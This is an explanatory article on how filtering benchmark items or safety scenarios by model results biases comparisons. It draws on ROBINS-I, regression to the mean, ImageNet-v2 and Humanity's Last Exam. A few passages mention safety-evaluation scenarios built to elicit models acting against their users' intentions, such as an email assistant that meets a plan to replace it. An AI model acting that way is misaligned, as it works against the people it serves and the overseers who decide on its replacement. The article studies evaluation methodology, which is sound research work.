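# Outcome-dependent filtering of benchmark items and evaluation scenarios

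## What gets filtered, and what ROBINS-I means by selection bias

Outcome-dependent filtering means keeping or dropping test material because of how an AI model did on it. It is common in AI evaluation, usually for sensible reasons. People who build benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) drop questions that an existing model already answers, and people who test models for dangerous behaviour drop situations in which nothing dangerous happened. But a comparison on the remaining material can be wrong, or correct but less meaningful than it seems. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are missing from the analysis, and they have built a tool, ROBINS-I, for judging how much it threatens a given result.

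In an invented example, a team writes 1,000 exam questions and runs an existing model on all of them. That model gets 600 right. The team deletes those 600, runs its own new model on the other 400, and reports that the new model scores 30% and the old one scores zero.

Each question, together with its scoring key, is an item. The original 1,000 items are the candidate pool, and the 400 the team kept are the retained set. The old model is the reference model because the team used its results to choose which items to keep, and the outputs used for that choice are the filter run. The old model's score of zero comes from the filter run and was guaranteed, because the team deleted every item on which the model scored points. If the team ran the old model again on the 400 items after finalizing the list, those outputs would be a fresh run. Models usually vary somewhat between runs, so the old model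 would probably score some points the second time. This would be an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of cases selected for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again.

Safety evaluations often use scenarios instead of exam questions. A scenario is a constructed situation in which researchers observe a model's behaviour, usually over many runs. For example, the model might be an office email assistant that encounters a plan to replace it. The other terms have the same meaning as they do for exam questions.

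### Three practices and their motives

Some benchmark builders drop every item that a reference model, or enough of a panel of models, answers correctly. Others use adversarial filtering, an automated procedure that repeatedly removes or replaces material a trained classifier gets right. Safety teams run pilots, then drop or rewrite the scenarios in which the behaviour they want to study did not appear.

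*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, kept only questions that existing models failed to answer. Adversarial filtering goes back to *SWAG* (2018), a multiple-choice test of everyday inference. Its builders started with a large stock of wrong answers for each question, then replaced those that their classifier identified as wrong with ones it misclassified. *HellaSwag* (2019) used the same method with a stronger classifier.

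Teams usually filter benchmark items because of saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near its ceiling and too close to tell the models apart reliably. It found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined, and more often in older ones. An item that every model answers correctly adds the same point to every score, so it doesn't help show which model is better. If 900 of 1,000 items are like that, only the other 100 can distinguish the models, but the team still pays to run all 1,000. *Humanity's Last Exam* opens with this problem, noting that by January 2025 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad academic test that had once been hard for them.

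Safety teams risk wasting runs on scenarios in which no model ever misbehaves, because the result is zero under every condition and there is no effect to measure. For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models to find out what makes a model act against its users' intentions. They typically saw no such behaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they modified the scenarios to elicit it. They accept this kind of tuning when the aim is only to show that a safeguard can fail, but warn that it leads to circular analysis when the aim is to explain the behaviour. In circular analysis, researchers pick material because it shows an effect and then count that effect as a finding.

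Some papers filter questions by model responses for reasons other than difficulty, so a reader looking for the word "difficulty" can miss the filter. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, drops multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answered correctly, to stop assistants from relying on knowledge memorised in training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a set of multiple-choice questions in which one option is the misaligned one. Its builders ran three frontier models ten times on each question and rejected the question if any of the three chose the misaligned option more than 20% of the time, reasoning that such a question must be ambiguous. The rejected questions may be ambiguous, but they are also the ones on which those three models looked worst, so if anyone later reports the models' scores on the remaining questions, the models will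 look better aligned than they would on the full set.

So a filter is best judged by its rule, whatever reason is given for it. The rule also suggests the direction of the bias. Keeping only the items a reference model fails makes that model look weak. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety test, did the opposite, keeping only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Refusing is the safe response, and the paper warns that models used in building the test may have an advantage on it.

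### What ROBINS-I is for

Before medical reviewers combine the results of many studies, they have to decide how far to trust each one. A risk-of-bias tool is a structured form for that decision. The reviewer takes a single result and considers, one known kind of bias at a time, how the study's conduct could have pushed it away from the truth.

ROBINS-I ("Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies - of Interventions") is a tool for assessing bias in studies that compare treatments without allocating them at random, for instance by following patients whose doctors chose the drug. Sterne, Hernán and colleagues (2016) developed it because reviewers had no satisfactory tool for this. Two popular older instruments, the Newcastle-Ottawa and Downs-Black tools, mixed questions about whether a result was biased with questions about whom it applied to. ROBINS-I separates the two, which is the main reason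 it is useful for benchmarks.

The form divides bias into domains, such as confounding, missing data and selection of participants. In each domain the reviewer answers broadly factual signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". The answers lead to a judgement of low, moderate, serious or critical risk. The current form, *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* (Sterne, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), uses "risk" to mean the risk of material bias, which is bias large enough to change the size of the estimated effect in an important way. Each judgement applies to one numerical result, not to a whole study. In the invented case, the gap between the old and new models may therefore deserve a much higher risk rating than a comparison between the new model and a third model on the same 400 items.

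The domain numbering differs between versions of ROBINS-I. The 2016 original had seven domains, with selection of participants as Domain 2. The ROBINS-I V2 development group (2024) launched Version 2 on 22 November 2024, still with seven domains, and moved selection to Domain 3. Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* (2025) dates the release to 2025, and the form dated 20 November 2025 has six domains. The developers removed the domain on departures from the intended treatment and now handle these departures under confounding where they matter.

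Version 2 also added algorithms that turn the answers in each domain into a proposed judgement, which the reviewer may override by giving a reason. In the 2016 version, reviewers weighed the answers and formed the judgement themselves. The algorithms make two reviewers' ratings easier to compare, but they also make the exact answer to each question matter more. The developers' website, *Welcome to the website for the ROBINS-I tool* (2025), still describes the latest form as a revised draft, so anyone who records a judgement should also note the form's date.

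### The target trial and the folic acid studies

A result can only be biased relative to some correct answer. In ROBINS-I, the reviewer defines that answer by imagining a target trial, a hypothetical randomised experiment with the same kind of participants, the same treatments and the same outcome as the study. If the study had no bias, its result would match the trial's, apart from chance. The trial doesn't have to be one that anyone could run. In 2016, Sterne and colleagues gave the example of a trial that assigns people to start smoking, which no ethics board would approve but which still defines the effect a study of smokers is meant to estimate.

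Selection bias is a difference between the study and the target trial caused by who or what was included in the analysis. The 2025 form from Sterne and colleagues narrows it to bias from "conditioning on a common effect of the intervention and the outcome". A common effect is something that both influence. In the simplest case, conditioning on it means analysing only the cases where it took a particular value.

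The form's example is research on whether folic acid supplements in pregnancy prevent neural tube defects, which are malformations of the brain and spine. For practical reasons, many of the studies counted only babies born alive. Sterne, Hernán and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study* that folic acid makes a live birth more likely and a neural tube defect makes one less likely. Live birth is therefore a common effect of the treatment and the outcome, and these studies selected for it.

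In an invented example, 10,000 women take the supplement, 10,000 do not, and it has no effect on defects, so 100 pregnancies in each group have one. Without the supplement, 80% of unaffected pregnancies and 25% of affected ones end in a live birth. With it, the figures are 90% and 50%. A researcher who counts every pregnancy finds the same defect rate in both groups, but one who counts only live births finds 25 defects among 7,945 babies without the supplement, or 31 per 10,000, and 50 among 8,960 with it, or 56 per 10,000. The supplement then seems to nearly double the risk of a defect, even though it has no effect on that risk.

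The size of the error depends on how much the supplement raises each survival rate. If it had raised both in the same proportion, the two defect rates among live births would have matched, and the restriction would not have biased this comparison. The term is "risk of bias" because a study's structure shows that a distortion can arise, but only further evidence shows how large it is.

### Reading a benchmark in the tool's terms

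The vocabulary translates without much strain.

| ROBINS-I | Benchmark | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Items | Scenarios |
| Intervention and comparator | New model and old model | Two models, or one model with and without a treatment such as extra safety training |
| Outcome | Score on the item | Whether the model misbehaves |
| Eligibility criteria | Rule for keeping an item | Rule for keeping a scenario |
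| Start of the intervention | First output that counts towards the result | The same |

In the invented case, staying in the retained set corresponds to live birth. Whether an answer from the old model stays in the analysis depends on whether it is wrong, while the new model's answers have no effect on which items stay. So whether an answer is kept depends on both which model gave it and whether it is right. If the team had instead removed 600 items for bad grammar before running any model, neither model's answers would have affected which items stayed, and the problem would not have arisen.

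ROBINS-I doesn't fit benchmarks perfectly. Sterne and colleagues wrote it for studies that follow people over time, and several of its questions, such as those about patients who were already taking a drug when the study began, have no obvious counterpart here. But the target trial is much easier to run with benchmarks, because an item can go to every model as many times as the budget allows, while a patient usually gets one treatment, once. A sceptical reader could often run the trial by fixing the list of items, giving all of them to both models afresh, and comparing the results.

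### A distorted comparison and an unrepresentative set

A filter can distort the comparison on the retained set, and the retained set may not represent anything wider. A filtered result can have either problem without the other.

The 2024 chapter by Sterne and colleagues uses "selection bias" only for bias that would arise even if there were no true effect. They note that restricting a study to people with no other illnesses may make it less useful to doctors, whose patients often have several, but does not bias the result for the people studied.

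The "even if nil" condition gives a quick check. If the team's new model were the old one under another name, the true difference would be zero. Yet the renamed copy, running for the first time on the 400 items, would probably get a few right, while the original would keep its zero from the filter run. The comparison is distorted because it would show a difference between two identical models. If both were run again on the fixed list, their scores would differ only by chance.

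Fresh runs do not help answer the second question. Suppose the two models are equally good over the whole pool, but the old one is weak in chemistry and the new one in history. Deleting the items the old model got right leaves a set heavy in chemistry, and the new model wins on it however often anyone repeats the test. The new model really is better on those 400 items, but this does not support the claim that it is better at exams, and the result makes it look too good relative to the candidate pool. The same problem arises in medicine when a trial enrols only patients whom drug A has already failed and then randomises them between A and B. If B wins, that is sound evidence about such patients, but it is poor evidence about everyone else.

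A severe filter therefore does not prove that a comparison is distorted. The 2025 form illustrates eligibility criteria with a study by Magid and colleagues of two second-line drugs for high blood pressure. The study began with 1.6 million patients and kept 15,540 (under 1%), all of whom needed a second drug because a first drug, a thiazide, had not controlled their blood pressure. The thiazide is like a reference model that is not itself in the comparison. The form treats this restriction as describing whom the study is about.

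Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, makes a similar distinction for AI. A fixed rule that does not use model outputs changes which population a ranking describes, whereas a filter based on model outputs can also put the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. Li compared filtering panels of eight models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. When four of the eight came from one family, other models in that family that were not on the panel scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models outside the family, than when the panel was more mixed. The effect is small, and it is what one would expect if models in the same family share weaknesses.

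## Working out how far a filter shifts the scores

The more items the old model failed by chance in the filter run of the invented exam, the more its score of zero would rise on a fresh run. Items it can't answer at all would still add nothing to its score.

### Items a model failed by chance

A model's answers vary between runs, so each item has a success probability, p, the share of a very large number of runs in which the model would get it right. A filter run gives only one success or failure per item, or at most a few, so it doesn't reveal p.

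Suppose p follows a Beta distribution across the candidate pool. Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). Beta(2, 2) is a hump centred on 50%, so the model gets many items right about half the time, and few nearly always or nearly never.

Now keep only the items that the model fails k times in a row. An item with success probability p survives with probability (1 − p)^k. With k = 1, an item at 90% survives one time in ten and an item at 10% survives nine times in ten, so the retained set leans towards hard items but still contains some easy ones. The height of the Beta curve at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Multiplying it by (1 − p)^k just adds k to the second exponent, so the retained items follow Beta(a, b + k). The average of that curve is the score to expect on a fresh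 run:

expected fresh score = a / (a + b + k)

With Beta(2, 2), the model scores 50% on the whole pool. On the items it failed once, it should score 2/5, or 40%, the next time. On the items it failed four times in a row, it should score 2/8, or 25%. Its score in the filter run is 0% in both cases. The stricter filter produces a smaller error because four failures are better evidence than one that an item is hard, but it keeps only one in seven items instead of one in two.

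The spread of p matters as much as the number of runs. In each of these three pools the model averages 50%.

| Pool | Typical item | Fresh score after one failure | Fresh score after four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.2, 0.2) | Almost always right or almost always wrong | 14% | 5% |
| Beta(2, 2) | In between | 40% | 25% |
| Beta(20, 20) | Close to a coin toss | 49% | 45% |

In the last pool, a failure says almost nothing about the item, so the filter removes half the pool and barely changes its difficulty.

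This is regression to the mean, for which medical statisticians have a general formula. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* gives the version for normally distributed measurements with average μ and standard deviation σ. If researchers select the people below some cutoff, the group's expected average on the first measurement is μ − Cσ, where C depends on how extreme the cutoff is. On the second measurement it is μ − Cσρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two measurements, so the group's expected distance from μ is multiplied by ρ. Suppose a model's essays average 60 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and a team keeps the tasks that scored below 45. C is then about 1.53, and the retained tasks average 37. If scores on two runs correlate at 0.6, the same tasks should average 46 next time, with no change in the model or the tasks.

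Scores can regress toward the mean without anything pulling them back. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* uses Francis Galton's example of parents and children, with a correlation of 0.5 between their heights. Parents one standard deviation taller than average have children who are, on average, half a standard deviation taller than average. Any two measurements with that correlation would show the same pattern.

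For items scored right or wrong, the calculation doesn't need the Beta curve. If the model's average score over the pool is m, and its results on two separate runs have a correlation of ρ across items, its expected score on a new run of the items it failed in one run is m × (1 − ρ). For Beta(2, 2) the correlation is 0.2, which gives 50% × 0.8 = 40%, as before. Anyone with two runs of the reference model on the full candidate pool can therefore estimate how far its zero on the filtered items falls below its expected score on a new run.

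Psychologists studying unconscious learning often make the same mistake with people. They test how aware participants were of some material, then analyse only those who seemed unaware. *Regressive research* simulates 200 participants to show the problem with selecting them after the fact. Some of those with low awareness scores were aware but did badly on the test, just as a model can usually do some of the items it failed.

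### Items only one model knows

If there is no randomness, models A and B each repeat their own answer every time they are given the same item. Suppose each answers 600 of the 1,000 items in a pool correctly, and so scores 60%. Both answer 400 items correctly, only A answers another 200 correctly, only B answers a different 200 correctly, and both get the last 200 wrong.

A team uses A as the reference model and keeps the 400 items it fails, of which B answers 200 correctly and fails the other 200. A scores 0% and B scores 50%. Rerunning A leaves its score at zero, as in the chemistry and history example. The gap arises because the filter removed the 200 items that only A answers correctly but kept the 200 that only B does.

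The size of the gap depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. The next table keeps both models at 60% and changes only the number of items that each gets right and the other gets wrong.

| Known to A alone, and to B alone | Known to both | Known to neither | B's score on A's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 each | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| 240 each | 360 | 160 | 60% |
| 200 each | 400 | 200 | 50% |
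| 100 each | 500 | 300 | 25% |
| 40 each | 560 | 360 | 10% |
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 0% |

At 240 each, the models' errors are unrelated, and B scores the same on A's failures as on the whole pool. As the errors overlap more, B also fails more of the items A fails, and the gap between the models narrows. If both models answer exactly the same items correctly, filtering on A is the same as filtering on B, and both models score zero.

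The filter can also reverse the order of the models. Suppose B correctly answers only 100 of the 400 items A fails, instead of 200. A leads by 60% to 50% over the whole pool, but B leads by 25% to 0% on those 400 items. A reader who saw only the second result would get both the direction and the size of the difference wrong.

### Separating the two in one result

Real filters usually involve some of each. The formula for a single failure covers both if ρ can also be the correlation between two different models' results. Suppose A and B both average m over the pool, and B's results correlate at ρ with A's filter run. B should then score m × (1 − ρ) on the items A failed. In the 1,000-item example, m is 60% and ρ is one sixth, so B should score 60% × 5/6 = 50%, which matches the earlier count.

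Suppose A and B both average 60%, A's results on two runs correlate at 0.8, and A's results correlate with B's at 0.5. The team keeps the items A failed once.

| | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Retained set, A's score from the filter run | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| Retained set, A's score from a fresh run | 12% | 30% | 18 points |

Noise in the filter run accounts for 12 points of the 30-point lead in the second row, and these disappear when the team reruns A. The other 18 come from A's particular weaknesses, and more runs of A on these items will measure them more precisely but not remove them. A fresh run therefore leaves more than half of the error in a claim about the whole pool.

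The same arithmetic applies to models that the team never used for filtering. Suppose a model C also averages 60% but resembles A more closely, with a correlation of 0.7. C should score 18% on the retained set, 12 points behind B, even though the two are equally accurate over the whole pool and neither score comes from the filter run. The family effect that Li found on programming tasks is a mild case of this.

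A filter can also make a gap look bigger just by reducing the number of items. Suppose two models score 95% and 93% on 1,000 items, and both get the same 900 right. If the team removes those 900, the scores become 50% and 30%. The lead is still 20 items, but it has grown from 2 percentage points to 20. Both gaps are correct, but they describe different sets of items, so a gap in points on a hard benchmark such as *Humanity's Last Exam* can't be compared directly with a gap on an unfiltered one.

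### The winner's curse and the exaggeration ratio

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described a version of the noise problem in 1971, as Thaler (1988) recounts in *The Winner's Curse*. Several firms bid for the right to drill on the same piece of land, which is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are correct on average, but some are too high and some too low, and the firms with high estimates tend to bid more. So the winner has probably overestimated the oil. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes the engineers' statement that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize" and supports a more general form of the idea with a mathematical model.

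Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than the jar was worth. The evidence from real oil leases is more mixed. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found that firms lost money on average. Another analysis of the same sales used different assumptions and found that the firms would have made a profit, although 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

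A team that keeps the items a reference model fails gets the same bias in the opposite direction, because it keeps the lowest scores instead of the highest. The winner's curse gets worse with competition. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a firm might feel fine about beating two or three rivals, but should feel "Ill" about beating 50. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, describe a similar pattern when statisticians choose the best of several statistical models by a noisy score. They report that the winner's score is typically too high and that the excess tends to grow with the number of candidates, but is negligible when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. Suppose ten models would each get 60% in the long run, and each takes its own random sample of 400 items. The best of the ten will score about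 64% on average. With 50 models, the best will average between 65% and 66%.

Sometimes a team selects whole comparisons, rather than items, by their results. For example, it may keep a scenario because a safeguard seemed to reduce misbehaviour in it. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives two measures of how misleading this can be. Both start from a true effect and the standard error of the study's estimate, which is the typical size of its chance error. They describe what would happen if the study were repeated many times and only the statistically significant estimates were kept, meaning those about two standard errors or more from zero. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of those estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of them that point in the wrong direction.

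The ratio depends on the study's power, which is its chance of reaching significance. At 80% power, the usual standard in public health, the true effect is 2.8 standard errors and the ratio is only 1.12. Gelman and Carlin say the ratio starts to become a problem at about 50% power, where it is roughly 1.4. It rises to about 2.5 when the true effect is one standard error. Estimates with the wrong sign become a serious problem below about 10% power.

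Their main example is a study of 2,972 Americans, which found that 56% of very attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The standard error was 3.3 points, so a difference had to be at least 6.5 points to be significant. Earlier research had found that differences in the sex ratio are usually about one point or less. If the true difference was one point, a significant estimate would be 8 times too large on average and would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction. If the true difference was a tenth of a point, a significant estimate would be 77 times too large on average and would be in the wrong direction nearly half the time.

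Benchmarks can easily be this small. Suppose one model is truly 2 points better than another, both score around 60%, and each takes a separate sample of 400 items. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points. If teams published only statistically significant gaps, those gaps would average about 8 points, four times the true gap, and about one in sixteen would favour the worse model.

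The calculation's obvious weakness is that it needs the true effect. Gelman and Carlin insist on taking a plausible value from outside the study, since the study's own estimate is the number being checked, but in AI evaluation there is often no outside literature to take it from. Gelman later wrote in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he wouldn't typically use these tools himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. This surprised Lakens, who notes in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025) how firmly the original article had recommended them. Where a team did keep results because they were significant, the ratio still describes what that rule does, but it is better to calculate it for several plausible effects than to rely on one.

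### The ImageNet-v2 case

The best-measured example of selection noise in machine learning is from 2020 and concerns image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each with a label such as "goldfish" or "throne". Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built a second test set, ImageNet-v2, to find out whether models that did well on the original would do equally well on new photographs collected the same way. Their paper, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), reported that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points.

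They had tried to make the new set as easy as the old one. For each photograph, they measured its selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agreed that the label fitted. Photographs with a high selection frequency are generally easier for models too. They then drew new photographs from a large pool of Flickr images so that the selection frequencies matched those in ImageNet. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, 40% of the new goldfish pictures did too. This filter used human votes rather than model outputs, so it isn't outcome-dependent filtering in the strict sense, but noise enters in the same way.

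Most photographs had only about ten votes. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this made the measure noisy, and that the same score meant different things in the two pools. ImageNet's builders had already screened their photographs for quality, while the Flickr pool contained many poor ones. So among photographs with eight votes out of ten, one from Flickr was more likely than one from ImageNet to be a mediocre picture that had scored well by chance. Matching photographs across the pools by votes therefore put worse ones in the new set.

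Engstrom and colleagues explain this with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. Someone flips every coin ten times. Of the fair coins, they keep only those that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same recorded results as the rigged ones, so telling them apart requires more flips, such as another ten.

They also work out a simple version with Beta curves. If ImageNet's true selection frequencies follow Beta(a + 1, b) and Flickr's follow Beta(a, b), then matching on n votes produces a blend of the two. The unwanted Flickr part has weight (a + b)/(a + b + n), so no finite number of votes removes it completely. The pool average has the same weight in the earlier item calculation, with runs in place of votes. With a and b both equal to 2, the Flickr part makes up 29% of the blend after ten votes and 9% after 40.

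To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 annotators per photograph, for all of ImageNet-v2 and part of ImageNet. The original measurements had put the average selection frequency at 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-v2, so the matching seemed to have worked. In the new votes, the averages were 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. Both were higher than before, probably because the researchers screened the new annotators and paid them more. But annotators saw photographs from both sets mixed together and didn't know which was which, so the change of method is unlikely to explain the gap between the two sets.

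The original votes support the same conclusion. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per photograph and held back the others as a check. The matched photographs averaged 71% on the votes used to choose them and 69% on the votes held back. Using fewer votes also made the new set harder for models, as the explanation predicts. Accuracy dropped by about 12 points with ten votes and 14 with five.

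Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how much of the accuracy drop came from this bias. The drop averaged 11.7 points across the models they tested. When they reweighted ImageNet-v2 so that its selection frequencies, as measured by the 40 new votes, matched ImageNet's, the drop shrank to 5.7 points. That figure is still too high, because 40 votes are also noisy and the reweighting repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. They tried two ways of removing the remaining bias. The first was the jackknife, which leaves out one annotator at a time and recalculates the result to estimate how it would change with more annotators. It gave a drop of 4.6 points. The second, a statistical model of the true selection frequencies behind the votes, gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

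So by their preferred estimate, noisy matching accounts for about 8 points of the original 11.7-point drop. The exact share depends on the statistical model, but even the crudest correction removes half of the drop. The bias also affected comparisons between models. In the original results, each extra point on ImageNet corresponded to about 1.13 extra points on ImageNet-v2, so better models appeared to gain more on the new photographs than on the old ones. After the correction, the figure was 1.01 ± 0.09.

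Shankar and several colleagues published the nearest thing to a reply from the ImageNet-v2 side in the same year. They tested people on both sets and found that people did about as well on the new photographs as on the old ones. On this view, even if selection frequency explains why models did worse on the new photographs, the drop still shows a weakness in the models, since people cope with the same photographs. That is a fair point about the models' robustness, but the original comparison is still flawed, because it was meant to hold selection frequency constant and didn't.

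Later work offers another explanation for part of the drop. Many photographs show several objects, and a model loses the point if it names a correct object that isn't the official label. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, cite an estimate by Shankar's group that 34.4% of ImageNet-v2 photographs have more than one valid label, against 30.0% in ImageNet. They tested 315 models with a scoring method that allows for this, and the gap between the two sets shrank substantially. Their explanation and Engstrom's may account for some of the same drop, so the two reductions can't be added together. The two effects are unlikely to be the same, though, because a photograph of several objects can have a high selection frequency for its official label and still be hard for a model, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification*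 (2020) notes. That paper also acknowledges the selection-frequency bias in its own measurements, where the effect was too small to change any conclusion.

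## Benchmarks that keep only what a reference model fails

Engstrom and colleagues could measure the bias in ImageNet-v2 because they had the annotators' votes. Readers of a benchmark paper usually have less information and have to reconstruct the filter from a few sentences, some of them in an appendix. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) is a good paper to practise on because it gives the rule, the models and the counts, though not all in one place. *Nature* published it under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, 2026).

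### Reconstructing the filter in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts wrote the questions, and an automatic check ran several leading models on each one before its author could submit it. All questions went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview, which can't read images (Appendix B.1).

An exact-match question, which requires a specific short answer, qualified only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question qualified if at most one model got it right, because one success could be a lucky guess.

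The main text gives a different rule for multiple-choice questions, which make up about a quarter of the exam. It requires the models to do worse, on average, than random guessing. With five options, a guess succeeds 20% of the time. If one of six models answers a text-only question correctly, the success rate is 17%, so the question passes under both rules. If one of four models answers an image question correctly, the rate is 25%, so the question passes only under the appendix's rule. With seven or more options, a text-only question that one model answers correctly also passes only under the appendix's rule.

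The team logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. After human review, 2,500 of these became the public exam. Question writers could reword a question that didn't stump the models and try again, so the attempts probably covered far fewer than 70,000 distinct questions. Dividing 13,000 by 70,000 gives 19%, which therefore probably understates the share of distinct questions that stumped the models.

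The cut from 13,000 to 2,500 relied on human judgement, so most of the outcome-dependent filtering happened at the first step. In a smaller round of filtering after release, the team looked for questions that models could answer only with web search, checked them by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find.

### The first scores, and the scores since

*Humanity's Last Exam* reported these results for the final set of questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini took only the text questions.

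| Model | Score | Used in the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | No |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | No |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | No |

The filter models' scores come from new runs. In the filter run, they would have scored zero on every exact-match question. The paper attributes the non-zero scores to noise in the models' outputs, since a model can guess right on one run and wrong on the next. It adds that the low scores are partly by design and that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

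That explanation is sound, and the lowest scores may not reflect any knowledge. A model that guessed on every multiple-choice question and left the rest blank would score about 5% on the whole exam if each of those questions had five options, and somewhat less in reality because some have more. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score at about that level or below it.

The filter is most likely to have distorted the comparison between o1 and o3-mini. It removed exact-match questions that o1 got right in the filter run, but kept those that only o3-mini could answer. o3-mini's lead of about 5 points could come partly from the filter, partly from real improvement, since o3-mini was the newer model, and partly from leaving out the image questions. The published scores don't separate these effects. Grok 2 wasn't in the filter either, but it scored about the same as GPT-4o, so being left out didn't guarantee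 a visible advantage. To get an exact-match question right, Grok 2 had to succeed where every model in the filter had failed, including the much stronger o1.

Scores have risen a long way since then. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 40.4% of the text-only questions right, Claude Opus 4.6 got 39.0% and GPT-5.2 got 33.4%. For physics alone, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from September 2026, with GPT-5.6-Sol at 47.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 47.0%, both using tools.

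None of these newer models helped choose the questions, so noise in the filter run doesn't disadvantage any of them in particular. They could still share weaknesses with the models that did. Of the six models that screened text-only questions, four came from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Anthropic, with none from xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. If the family effect that Li found on programming tasks applies here, it slightly disadvantages OpenAI's later models. Li's estimate of 0.66 points is much smaller than the 7-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, although the effect could be larger with a different panel and subject.

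### SimpleQA's weaker rule

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as "adversarially collected against GPT-4 responses", but its filter was much looser than HLE's. Question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep a question if at least one answer was incorrect. For most of the collection, all four were GPT-4 models with different release dates. Towards the end, the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that some easier questions would get through.

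The next table compares this rule with HLE's exact-match rule for text-only questions, assuming that all models have the same chance of answering correctly, produce independent results, and never decline to answer.

| Each model's chance of success | Kept if all six models fail (HLE) | Kept if at least one of four fails (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 94% |
| 90% | One in a million | 34% |

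SimpleQA's rule removes many very easy questions and few others. This helps explain why GPT-4o scored 38.2% on SimpleQA but only 2.7% on HLE, though the two benchmarks' questions also differ greatly.

Wei and colleagues did check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. They ran Anthropic's Claude models, found that these didn't score very high either, and concluded that the set is probably hard for leading models in general. These are the results for the best Claude model at the time and for GPT-4o:

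| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |

The check shows that the questions are hard for Claude, but not how much the filter lowered GPT-4o's score. Measuring that would require both models' scores on questions written without the filter. The filter probably put GPT-4o at a disadvantage relative to Claude. GPT-4o still has more correct answers, so the claim that it knows more of these facts is fairly safe. The claim that GPT-4o makes more false statements than Claude is weaker. A question got into SimpleQA only if at least one of four OpenAI models, usually a GPT-4 version, had answered it wrongly, so a question that all four declined to answer would have been excluded. The filter therefore favored questions that those models tend to answer wrongly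 rather than decline, and it did not select for Claude's wrong answers.

### How the filter collects wrong answer keys

A reference model can fail an item because its answer is wrong or because the answer key is wrong. The filter can't distinguish these cases, so it keeps both kinds of item.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 items, 5% of which have a wrong answer key. The reference model solves 80% of the 950 sound items, and the team discards those, leaving 190. The model fails almost all of the 50 items with wrong keys, since even a correct answer is marked wrong. If it fails 95% of them, 47.5 remain on average. The retained set then has about 237 items, 20% of which have wrong keys.

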